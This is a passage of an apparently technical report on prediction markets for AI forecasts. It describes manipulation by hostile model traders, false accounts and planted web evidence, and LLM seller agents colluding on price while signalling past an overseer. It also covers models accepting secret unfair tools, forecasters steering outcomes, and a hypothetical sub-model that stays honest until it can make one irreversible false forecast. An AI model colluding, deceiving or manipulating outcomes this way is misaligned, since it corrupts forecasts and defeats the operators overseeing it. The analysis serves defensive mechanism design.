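A manipulator has the same effect if other traders can't predict which way it will push the price. They allow for any push they can predict. Hanson and Oprea find that the manipulator's average target has no effect on prices, while greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average.

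Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* distinguishes the effect of a particular manipulation after the fact from the effect of possible manipulation beforehand. A manipulator that buys more raises the price if everyone else's trades stay fixed. But other traders adapt in advance to the possibility of manipulation, so a particular attack may succeed even if manipulators do no harm on average.

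The argument assumes that someone can become informed, has enough money to act, and can trade against the manipulator. If an operator gives ten models a fixed set of documents, the extra profit cannot attract new information. In a market open to independent services, a service's owner might respond by paying for more searches or entering a better model.

### Laboratory tests

Early experiments supported Hanson and Oprea. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 test by Hanson, Oprea and Porter. An asset had three possible values. Half the traders knew that one value was wrong and the other half knew that another was wrong, so together they could identify the right one. In some markets, the experimenters also paid certain traders more if the median price was higher. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for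 it, and the manipulation failed.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could see prices but not trade. Manipulators earned a bonus if observers made a particular forecast. They tried to distort prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

In both experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses and could leave the loss-making trades to one another. Deck and colleagues removed these restraints. Eight traders each had a signal that was right two thirds of the time, and shares were worth 100 or 0. A single manipulator knew the true outcome and held a third of the cash. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much observers invested in the wrong outcome.

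Average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the value implied by all the signals together when there was no manipulator, 0.59 in a control with extra cash but no manipulator, and 0.02 in the session with manipulators. Inexperienced observers' investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, which is worse than guessing. Each version ran in only one session, but the difference is large.

The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they took part, so losses didn't discourage them. Knowing the answer may have helped them. The list of unfilled offers remained informative, because manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of offers. The most successful observers used the offers and ignored the prices. An LMSR has no such list, so an operator using one wouldn't have this source of information.

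### Shocks to 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation on the play-money site Manifold. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first group they bought YES shares until the price rose by five percentage points, in the second they bought NO shares until it fell by five points, and in the third they made no trades.

| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups | Share of the shock undone |
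|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The remaining gap was statistically significant each time. After a week, other traders had undone 33% of the shock in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the rest. They had undone 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus and 23% in the others. These differences fit the theory but narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

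A follow-up applied four-point shocks to 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars. Other traders again pushed prices part of the way back, but a gap remained throughout the six days with complete data. Play money alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

Unlike traders in the 2006 experiment, these traders had no reason to suspect a manipulator, and a five-point change looks like ordinary news. They also had little to gain from correcting it. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets where a shock would cost more than 200 units of play money, worth $2 in charitable donations. If a shock to a market at 50% cost the full $2, a trader who undid it could expect to gain about ten cents.

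Traders on Manifold also disagreed more and had less complete information than those in the laboratory. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 risk-averse traders with beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1 undid only about 40% of a shock, even after prices had settled. Those who disagreed with the new price didn't want to risk enough money to fully reverse the shock.

The earlier formula for risk-averse traders gives a similar result for the LMSR. Let T be the sum of the traders' risk tolerances, and suppose each trader's belief gives weight λ to the market's log-odds and 1 − λ to its own. If a manipulator buys shares and keeps them, the fraction of its change in log-odds that remains is

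b / (b + (1 − λ)T).

With b = 100 and ten traders who each have a risk tolerance of $100, 9% of the change remains if the traders ignore the price, 33% if λ is 0.8, and all of it if λ is 1. This conflicts with the goal of pooling private information, because traders have to learn from prices to combine their evidence, but the more they trust prices, the longer a false price lasts.

The field experiment measured how long prices stayed distorted. The distortions probably did little damage to accuracy, because shifting a correct price by five points adds only 0.0025 to its expected Brier penalty. But Rasooly and Rozzi made just one trade per market, and they think repeated trades of varying size could have a larger effect. They also expect shocks to last longer in very large markets, where reversing them takes more money.

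### Hostile language models

Begin and colleagues also ran their LMSR market of ten Llama copies with some hostile traders, which were told to find the truth and bet against it. For comparison, other copies debated the same kind of question, and the hostile ones argued for the answer they thought was wrong. The table gives each method's accuracy.

| Honest copies | Hostile copies | LMSR market | Debate |
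|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate was more accurate than the market with one hostile copy but less accurate with nine. Only the last of the four comparisons shows a difference outside the margins of error, and the market figure in the first may result from the labelling error mentioned earlier. With nine hostile copies, the market was still about 11 points less accurate than a single honest copy working alone, which scored 70.2%.

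Begin and colleagues say debate collapsed because misleading arguments spread faster than the copies could correct them. The market probably held up better because its hostile copies lost money. Whenever a hostile copy correctly identified the answer, it bet on the other one, lost its stake, and had less to bet on later questions.

In another test, a program made hostile copies skip a bet if the price of the right answer was above 0.65. They skipped nearly half their trades. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with two honest and eight hostile copies, and from 58.4% to 75.2% with one honest and nine hostile. (The starting figures come from separate control runs, so they differ from those in the previous table.)

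Begin and colleagues conclude that the rising cost of moving an LMSR price can make manipulators deter themselves. But in their experiment the program decided when the hostile copies stopped, and it used the answer key to do so. Once the price of a right answer was high enough, the program's rule protected it, while wrong answers stayed open to change. On questions that the honest copies got wrong, hostile copies often made the same mistake and bet against that wrong answer, which pushed the price toward the right one. This may explain why two honest copies among eight hostile ones seemed to do better than an honest copy alone. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a manipulator would behave if it chose its own trades.

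Other evidence on hostile models in markets is scarce. Galanis varied the starting price as a stand-in for manipulation, but no trader earned anything for making the price wrong. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes a scheme in which one model argues to change another's forecast, but its tests assumed both models acted in good faith.

### False identities and refilled budgets

Budgets that carry over between questions can limit the total damage. Suppose the nine honest models and one hostile model each start with $100 and bet by the Kelly rule. The honest models hold 90% of the money, so by the earlier guarantee, the market's total log loss exceeds theirs by at most ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, over any number of questions. If the hostile model bets everything on no and the answer is yes, it adds the full 0.105 on that question and has no money left for later ones. In the linear pool,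 it could add 0.105 on every question that resolves yes.

The guarantee weakens if an owner can open accounts for free. With n hostile accounts that each receive $100, the limit becomes ln((9 + n)/9), which is 0.69 for nine accounts and 2.4 for ninety. Ninety accounts could also push the first price down to 0.07.

Refilling a single account with outside money has the same effect. An owner who adds $100 before each of 100 questions can raise the market's total log loss by at most ln(109/9), or 2.5. Under a linear pool, the increase would be 10.5 if every answer were yes. The market does better because the honest models win the added money and bet with it on later questions. It loses this advantage if the operator resets all budgets after each question.

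Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, apply a similar idea to systems that predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. They limit each account's effect on the next prediction so that the harm it could do never exceeds the good it has already done plus a small allowance, c/n. An attacker with n false accounts can do at most c total damage. For example, to limit total damage to at most 1 with up to 1,000 false accounts, each new account would get an allowance of 0.001.

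This protection also delays the influence of honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest participant that grows with the logarithm of n/c. Therefore, no useful system can resist an unlimited number of false accounts.

Limits of this kind apply only to the total damage across questions, so an account's owner can forecast honestly on 99 unimportant questions and spend the account's whole budget on the one they care about.

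### Planted evidence and outside interests

A manipulator may not need an account if it can change what the models read. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found that planted web content could change the decisions of AI trading systems, and that majority voting helped only while too few agents were compromised to decide the vote. If one false document lowers all ten models' forecasts from 0.8 to 0.5, every pooling method gives 0.5, and none of the models would profit, by its own forecast, from correcting it. A market does reward an eleventh model that hasn't read the document, but whoever planted the document can earn the same reward by buying yes shares at the false price, with an expected gain of $19.3 in the example above.

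Even without false evidence, an owner may have more to gain from a distorted forecast than it loses by betting. Suppose a market scoring rule pays k dollars per point of Brier score, the current price is correct, and the owner gains V dollars for each unit by which the forecast falls. If it lowers the forecast by δ, its expected profit is

Vδ − kδ²,

which is highest at δ = V/(2k). An owner that gains 40 cents per percentage point has V = $40. With k = $100, it lowers the forecast by 0.2, gaining $8 outside the market for an expected loss of $4 inside it. Raising k to $1,000 reduces the distortion to 0.02 but doesn't eliminate it. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate the smallest distortion that any mechanism can achieve. It depends on how strongly the reports affect the decision, how large the outside incentives are, and how much the operator can pay for accuracy.

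### Conditions for resistance

A market can resist one manipulator if honest traders have evidence the manipulator can't alter, trust that evidence enough to bet against the price, and have enough money and time to correct the price. Limiting how much each trader can spend helps ensure that honest traders have enough money. With a liquidity parameter of b = 100 and a limit of $50 per trader, a manipulator can lower the price from 0.8 to 0.49, and two honest traders can together restore it. The operator must be able to tell who owns each account, or one owner could get around the limit by opening more.

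According to Smart and Mark (2026), much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from markets with strict limits on individual positions. That evidence may not apply to markets where one trader can hold most of the money. But limits also restrict better-informed traders. Under the same $50 limit, a model certain of a yes could raise the price only from 0.5 to 0.70 on its own.

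## Collusion among models

Limits on each account do little if several accounts act together. Collusion here means coordinated reports or trades that earn money for a group of models, or their owners, at the expense of the operator, the other traders or the accuracy of the forecast. A colluding group may be trying only to earn more than honest reports would bring, rather than to change the forecast as a manipulator does. Proper scoring rules make these extra earnings possible.

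### Why proper scoring invites it

Suppose an operator rewards two models by their Brier scores, and the models estimate an event's probability at 0.4 and 0.8. If both report 0.6 instead, their combined penalty falls by 0.08 whether or not the event occurs.

| Reports | Combined penalty if yes | Combined penalty if no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 (honest) | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
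| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The score is still proper, so each model expects, by its own belief, to lose 0.04 by moving its report 0.2 away from that belief. The deal therefore works only if the two can compensate each other afterwards. If the answer is yes, the model at 0.4 has gained 0.20 and transfers 0.16 to its partner. If the answer is no, the partner has gained 0.28 and transfers 0.24 to the first model. Either way, each ends up 0.04 better off. An owner who runs both models doesn't need the transfers.

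In general, a group that reports its mean gains the sum of its members' squared distances from that mean, so doubling the disagreement quadruples the gain. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that every strictly proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions (one where the honest report is the only best one) gives a sure gain to any group whose members disagree. Models that already agree can't gain this way. Under the logarithmic score, the pair could both report their logarithmic pool, 0.62, and gain 0.184 whatever the answer.

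Forecasters can also take part in collusion without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts and submits their average on behalf of every forecaster. The portal pays each forecaster what its own forecast would have earned and keeps the difference. Its operator is sure to make a profit without knowing anything about the question. A company that passes questions on to several AI models could do the same.

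The harm from collusion depends on what the operator needs. If both models report 0.6, the mean is the same as under honest reporting, so an operator that needs only the mean loses only some money. But if it trusts the first model twice as much as the second, honest reports would have given it 0.53 instead of 0.6. Identical reports also hide which model is more accurate and make models that disagree widely appear to agree. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, add that the operator may not be able to recover the original beliefs from the reports. In this example, any shared report between about 0.553 and 0.632 guarantees the models a gain, so even the mean may be wrong.

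### What a group can take from wagers and markets

Payments under the weighted-score rule add up to zero, so a colluding group can take money only from participants outside it. Chun and Shachter show that a group holding a fraction f of all the stakes keeps a fraction 1 − f of the gain it would have under plain scoring. The table applies this to ten models with $100 each. Five estimate the probability at 0.4 and five at 0.8, and each colluding group has equal numbers of both.

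| Colluding models | Sure gain, Brier score at $100 a point | Sure gain, weighted-score wagers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8.00 | $6.40 |
| 4 | $16.00 | $9.60 |
| 6 | $24.00 | $9.60 |
| 8 | $32.00 | $6.40 |
| 10 | $40.00 | $0 |

When models place wagers, a colluding group's gain comes from the models outside it, so the group gains nothing if every model joins. The total gain is largest when the group holds half the money, and the gain per member is largest in small groups.

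The rule that Chen and colleagues designed to remove arbitrage from wagering stops a single participant from making a sure gain, but it doesn't stop a group. Suppose three models stake $100 each, and two of them change their forecasts from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.6. Under the weighted-score rule, the two together gain $2.67 at the third model's expense. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, they gain $4.00, which comes out of the operator's profit.

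WALLA I, the first of Luo and colleagues' two stake-setting schemes, has a different weakness. It compares each model's score with the average score of the others, so an owner with three accounts can use two of them as bad competitors for the third. If nobody else stakes anything, two accounts can report 0 and 1 with tiny stakes while the third reports 0.5. The third account's score then beats the average of the other two by 0.25 whatever the answer. With c = 1/2, it earns about 0.03 per question from the operator, even though its forecast carries no information about the answer. Stakes from honest models would dilute the effect. WALLA II avoids this particular trick because it would compare the third account's score with the score of the others' average forecast, which is also 0.5.

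The LMSR is harder to exploit. When colluders trade one after another, one colluder's deliberate loss is another's gain, so the group earns only what a single trader would have earned by making the same overall price change. Collusion doesn't change the operator's maximum loss either.

Chun and Shachter show that the sure gain returns in one case, when an outsider trades before each colluder and ignores the colluders' trades. Each colluder then starts from a price that the group doesn't control, as if the operator were paying it by a plain score. In an LMSR with b = 100, the models at 0.4 and 0.8 would together gain $18.40 if each moved the price to 0.62. Chun and Shachter call these conditions rather strong, and an outsider that learns from prices would violate them.

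Collusion harms the forecast more in markets where the balance of orders sets the price. In Kyle's model from the previous section, a single informed trader holds back to avoid revealing what it knows. If N informed traders compete, they trade more in total, and the price's squared error falls from σ_v²/2 to σ_v²/(N + 1). With the earlier values (σ_v of 20 cents and σ_u of 100 shares), ten competing traders expect to earn $5.75 in total and leave a squared error of 0.0036. If they agree to trade as one, they expect to earn $10 and leave a squared error of 0.02. Informed traders in an LMSR have no such reason to hold back, because a group that agrees on a probability earns most by moving the final price to that probability.

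### Payment rules that remove the sure gain

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent arbitrage by groups. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues came close to finding one in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020). Under their first rule, a group's total payment depends only on the sum of its reports. Raising the sum reduces the payment if the answer is no, and lowering it reduces the payment if the answer is yes, so the group can't change the sum in a way that earns more in both cases.

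This works only if every report stays at least some distance ε from 0 and 1. The payments are also impractical because they grow with the kth power of the gap between the sum of the n reports and n/2, and the proof requires k to exceed (n + 2)/(2ε). For five models reporting between 0.1 and 0.9, k must be above 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that the largest payments could be around 10¹³. The operator can scale all the payments down, but then models earn almost nothing when the average forecast is near 50%, whatever they report.

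Their second rule pays every model the score of the median report. A group can change its payment only by moving the median, which lowers that payment under one of the two answers. The payments are modest and reports can take any value, but the incentive for honesty is weaker. An honest report is never worse than a false one, though it makes a difference only when it affects the median. A model that guessed also earns as much as one that did the research. To distinguish the two, the operator can add a payment for being on the right side of 50%. Freeman and colleagues prove that the combined rule is still free of arbitrage if the median part is small enough.

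Neyman and Roughgarden then found a strictly proper rule with no arbitrage and no need for enormous powers. With m models, each receives

its own score − (m − 1)² × the score of the others' average forecast.

The multiplier removes the gain from collusion. Suppose two colluders are a distance d on either side of their mean. Moving to the mean improves their own Brier scores by 2d² in total. Each colluder's report is also one of the m − 1 reports in the average that its partner has to beat, so the move improves those average forecasts' scores by 2d²/(m − 1)² in total. Multiplying this second improvement by (m − 1)² makes it equal to the first, so the two cancel. The full rule has another term, which closes a loophole that appears when all but two of the models give an answer a probability of zero. An operator that accepts only reports strictly between 0 and 1 can leave that term out.

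The drawback is that each model's payment now depends mostly on how badly the others do. With ten models, the others' average forecast counts 81 times as much as the model's own. Models that trust one another can profit by misreporting together. Suppose ten models agree that the chance of yes is 50%, and a perfect score is 1. Honest reports bring each of them −60 points (the operator can add a constant to make payments positive). If they all claim to be certain of yes, each receives −80 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong, or −40 on average. Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge this weakness. The rule still counts as arbitrage-free because the group risks a lower payment than honest reports would bring, but the operator would get a forecast of 100% for an event the models consider 50% likely. Plain Brier payments don't have this problem, since a group that agrees on a probability does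 best by reporting it.

### Evidence that models coordinate

Most of the evidence comes from models that set prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Dou and colleagues and others in which programs trained by reinforcement learning coordinated without communicating, earned more than competitive profits and made markets less efficient. According to the same paper, Fish and colleagues ran an early test of language models in 2024 in which the models set prices for competing sellers, and prices stayed 30% to 40% above the competitive level.

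Agrawal and colleagues ran an experiment in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded lots of metal. Each lot cost the sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the buyers. In each of 30 rounds, every trader could post one offer, and a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. The researchers treated $90 as the competitive price. In some sessions, sellers could message one another. In others, an overseer model also read the messages and punished collusion by limiting them to five characters. In still others, sellers received a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission any that didn't keep healthy profit margins. All the sellers in the table are copies of GPT-4.1.

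| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could communicate planned to coordinate significantly more often, according to another model that scored their reasoning. They also asked for higher prices, but made less money in total because they completed fewer trades. For both price and profit, the margins of error overlap with those of sellers that could not communicate. The effects of pressure and oversight on price are clearer. When both applied, the overseer made almost no difference to the effect of pressure.

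The choice of model mattered less. In a separate test, the average price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mixture, and the margins again overlapped. Claude lowered its price more readily to get a deal.

High prices in this market are weak evidence of collusion. Five sellers with the same cost face five buyers with the same valuation, so supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, and $90 is only the midpoint. Sellers also read in the pressure note that management was tracking the average price of their trades, which gave each of them a reason to seek higher prices even without colluding.

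Struski and colleagues raised a broader objection in September 2026. Calling a high price collusive assumes that independent models would reach the competitive price, but in the double auctions described earlier they often didn't. One-cent price cuts, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as a possible signal between sellers, were also common in those auctions, even though traders couldn't send messages. The objection has less force against comparisons between sellers who could exchange messages and sellers who couldn't, because the silent sellers provide a baseline. However, the effect of messages on prices remains uncertain.

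Models seem willing to cooperate covertly. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found that most models would accept a secret advantage over other participants even when told it was unfair.

The results of these pricing experiments don't transfer directly to forecasting. Sellers all want a higher price and can see what the others are asking, whereas forecasters have no shared reason to push a forecast up or down, and the outcome eventually penalizes a false one. Where no outcome will settle the question, a group can agree on an uninformative answer without this risk. To collect the sure gain from a scoring rule, models also have to learn one another's beliefs, agree on a report and divide the gain afterwards. None of the pricing experiments tested whether they would, and neither did Galanis's prediction markets, because traders had no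 way to share profits.

### Explicit agreement and parallel behavior

Copies of one model often give the same answer without colluding, so their reports can look coordinated. Agrawal and colleagues treat similar asking prices as a sign of cooperation, but copies of GPT-4.1 might post similar prices without cooperating.

Some kinds of collusion still require communication. In the example with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8, neither model can calculate 0.6 without learning what the other believes. Under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, however, copies of a model could coordinate their exaggeration without exchanging a message. Ten copies that all believe 50% could each work out that they would earn more if all of them claimed to be certain of yes. Each copy would have to expect the others to follow the same reasoning, because a copy acting alone does better by reporting honestly.

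An operator can test whether copies of a model are communicating by changing what one copy reads. If a second copy's report changes although its own prompt hasn't, information is passing between them. If the copies are only behaving in parallel, the second report will stay the same. The operator needs to know which is happening because closing a communication channel doesn't affect parallel behavior, and replacing copies with different models may not stop an explicit agreement.

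### Countermeasures

Using models from separate developers makes parallel behavior less likely, but it also increases disagreement, which under proper scoring is the source of the sure gain from collusion. Agrawal and colleagues found that mixed groups of sellers didn't always coordinate less than groups using a single model. The mixed group had the highest total profit in their comparison of models, though not by a reliable margin.

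Hiding identities makes it harder for separate owners to find partners and share the proceeds. It doesn't stop a single owner from coordinating several accounts, and may help that owner avoid detection. Lambert and colleagues' weighted-score rule removes the gain from splitting one forecast among several accounts, but an owner of several models that disagree can still gain by averaging their forecasts before submitting them. In Agrawal and colleagues' markets, every message carried the sender's name, so the results don't show whether anonymity would have helped.

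When sellers there were limited to five characters, their prices became less alike, though they still tried to coordinate, for example by sending a downward arrow to suggest lower prices. Traders in an open market can also signal through their offers. Sealed reports in a single round prevent this, but they also prevent models from sharing evidence that could have improved the forecast. An operator that closes these channels should therefore give all the models the same documents where it can.

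A market already rewards traders for correcting errors. If a group pushed an LMSR price to 0.99 on a coin flip, an outsider that moved it back to 0.5 would expect to earn $161 with b = 100. This reward helps only when collusion makes the forecast worse. The two models that report 0.6 instead of 0.4 and 0.8 have a lower combined penalty than honest models would, whatever the answer, so an outsider may find no error to correct. To discover that the models disagreed, the operator would have to learn that they colluded, perhaps by paying one member of the group to reveal it. That could work if the members have separate owners, but if one owner controls all the accounts, there is no other party to inform on.

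## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike the forecasts in the examples so far, many public forecasts affect the outcome. Some are self-fulfilling. If a trusted source says that a bank will probably fail, depositors withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. Other forecasts are self-defeating because they make the predicted event less likely. A 2014 projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015, which assumed no further efforts to contain the disease, proved far too high. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes an assessment that the projection helped trigger the response that averted the worst case.

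Let f(p) be the true probability of an event once a forecast of p is public. The forecast is accurate only if p = f(p), which makes p a fixed point of f. Suppose a bank has three large depositors. Each independently withdraws with a probability equal to the published chance of failure, and the bank fails if at least two withdraw. Then

f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

Setting this equal to p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1.

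If the operator announces 0.45, the true probability becomes 0.425. Announcing 0.425 instead lowers it to 0.389, and further corrections give 0.336, 0.263, 0.171, 0.077, 0.017 and 0.001. Corrections starting from 0.55 approach 1 in the same way. A forecast of 0.5 is accurate but unstable, because f has a slope of 1.5 there and each correction makes a small error about 50% larger. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both perfectly accurate, so the operator can't choose between them on accuracy alone, even though the bank survives after only one of them.

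A continuous f always has a fixed point, by the same theorem that guarantees prices in logical induction. If f is discontinuous, it may have none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

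### What a single forecaster would report

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster that knows f and chooses the report with the best expected score. Under the Brier score, its expected penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

A forecaster whose forecasts affect outcomes can reduce the second term by making the outcome more certain, even if this makes the forecast somewhat less accurate. When forecasts don't affect outcomes, the forecaster has no control over that term.

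Oesterheld and colleagues derive a condition for the best report under any smooth proper score. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p, and let g be the slope of G. For a yes-or-no question, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(p) × (p − 1/2), so the misreport is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point (f′(p) = 0) or the report is exactly 50%.

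Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6), so that raising the forecast by ten points raises the true probability by four. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the expected penalty is 0.24. If the forecaster reports 0.8 instead, the true probability becomes 0.68, so the report is off by 12 points, but the expected penalty falls to 0.232. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader who owns many yes shares. The trader will buy a few more at a loss if doing so makes a yes more likely and raises the value of the rest.

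Every strictly proper score has this problem for some f, even when f has just one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. When f is a straight line with a slope of up to 0.5, the largest possible error is half the slope under the Brier score and about 0.22 times the slope under the logarithmic score.

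They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 random linear functions. On average, the best report was 0.100 from the true probabilities, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.152 from the fixed point.

When there are several fixed points, a symmetric score favors those with more certain outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank run with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected Brier penalty is 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at the other two, so a forecaster choosing among them would be indifferent between a 10% and a 90% chance of a run. Under their formula for how the forecast affects the probability of a run, the forecaster would do even better by announcing that a run is certain, because the true probability would then be 94.6% and the expected penalty 0.054.

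A different scoring rule can shrink the misreport on yes-or-no questions. If g(p) = exp(Kp), the misreport is f′(p)/K, which is at most one percentage point when K is 100 and the slope is at most 1. But a small misreport lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much at a belief of 2/3 as at 1/2, so the forecaster has almost no reason to be careful at the lower probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has a similar imbalance. The exponential rule also favors the highest fixed point, so it would reward announcing that the three depositors' bank will fail. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given maximum slope.

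### When many traders share the influence

Oesterheld and colleagues also analyze a simple market in which all traders report at once. The public forecast P is the average of their reports, weighted by each trader's share w of the capital, and each trader receives a proper score for its own report. Under the Brier score, a trader's best report satisfies

p − f(P) = w × f′(P) × (p − 1/2).

This is the earlier formula multiplied by w. A trader with little influence gains almost nothing by steering the outcome, so it reports accurately. The table uses the same f, whose fixed point is 0.6.

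| Traders | Public forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| One with half the capital, many tiny ones with the rest | 0.623 | 0.609 |
| Ten equal traders | 0.607 | 0.603 |
| A hundred equal traders | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| Ten equal traders maximizing their total score | 0.800 | 0.680 |

The last row shows that coordination removes the benefit of small shares, because the group has the same incentives as a single forecaster. Copies of one model could get the same result without communicating, as in the earlier collusion example.

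In the example of the bank with three depositors, very small traders could settle near any of the three fixed points. If they trade in turn and each moves the price slightly toward the true probability that the current price would produce, a market that opens at 0.45 will drift to 0 and one that opens at 0.55 will drift to 1. No trader steers the outcome for profit, but the operator's opening price could determine whether the bank fails. This extends the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, who leave repeated trading as an open question. Traders that foresaw the drift might move the price straight to 0 or 1.

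In a market scoring rule, a trader also pays its predecessor's score. This subtraction matters when a trader is large enough to change the outcome, and therefore its predecessor's score. Oesterheld and colleagues say that it doesn't matter, which is nearly true for tiny traders. Suppose an LMSR with b = 100 stands at 0.5, an accurate price for the three depositors' bank. If nobody trades afterwards, a trader that buys yes shares until the price is 0.99 makes failure almost certain and expects to gain $68. It could gain as much by moving the price to 0.01 and saving the bank. If another trader then moves the price from 0.99 to 0.01, the first loses $391 and the second gains about $459.

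The $50 spending limit described earlier would not prevent this. One trader could still raise the price to 0.70. At that price the true probability would be 0.78, so other traders would profit by raising the price further.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) applies this worry within a single AI system, a machine that learns to predict accurately and ends up interfering with the world. The story compares a learning system to a prediction market, since training gives more influence to the parts that predict well, just as a market gives more money to successful traders. In both cases, a participant can succeed by knowing more or by causing what it predicted. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems* recounts that the last narrator is a cluster of connections inside the machine that "thinks strategically". Training preserves this cluster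 because its useful predictions outweigh the errors it introduces when it manipulates events.

A lone forecaster gains by making the world predictable, but a trader gains most by causing events that others thought unlikely. In an LMSR with b = 100, a trader that can guarantee an event gains $10.5 if the event's price is 0.9 and $460.5 if it is 0.01.

People already trade on events they can influence. In 2017, an apparently fake poll showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a Stabenow win on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and one political scientist suspected that the poll was partly meant to move the market. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a trader who buys a contract on an asset's price and then trades the asset to push that price in the contract's favor. Ordinary buyers of the contract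 bear the loss. Manifold users also open markets on their own goals and can trade in them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that such markets overestimate how often people succeed.

Whether an AI predictor would behave this way depends on how it learns. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that ordinary learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. He argued that a system's forecast isn't available to it while it is still computing that forecast, and that searching for a forecast that makes itself true would require an extra step. Evan Hubinger disagreed, arguing that training favors simple models and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery for prediction and self-modeling than if it has a separate copy for each.

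Lukas Finnveden traced the disagreement to the training data. A system trained on a fixed set of past events can't affect the answers, but if its score depends on what happens after its forecasts are published, training can favor forecasts that make themselves true. Oesterheld and colleagues also distinguish between training methods. If each training step treats the observed outcome as given, the system should approach a fixed point without favoring the fixed points that score higher. If training instead tries out whole strategies and keeps those with the highest total scores, it rewards influence over outcomes. Selecting among competing models by their accumulated winnings looks more like the second method.

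Forecasts can also become self-fulfilling when the predictor isn't acting strategically. In an example by Vanessa Kosoy, a predictor says either A or B. If it says A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it says B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that its forecasts have no effect, and gives each answer with the probability it assigns to that outcome. If it says B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so it raises its estimate, says B more often, and eventually always says B. In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that using a predictor repeatedly could have this effect, and that giving two predictors each other's forecasts could too.

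Kosoy also raised a possibility closer to the parable. A sub-model with its own goals could predict honestly until it had gained influence, then make one false forecast with irreversible effects. Losing influence afterwards would not deter it if it had already achieved its goal. Capping each sub-model's share of the budget would limit this, but only if sub-models don't coordinate. None of these arguments shows that current models contain such sub-models.

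### Forecasts that guide decisions

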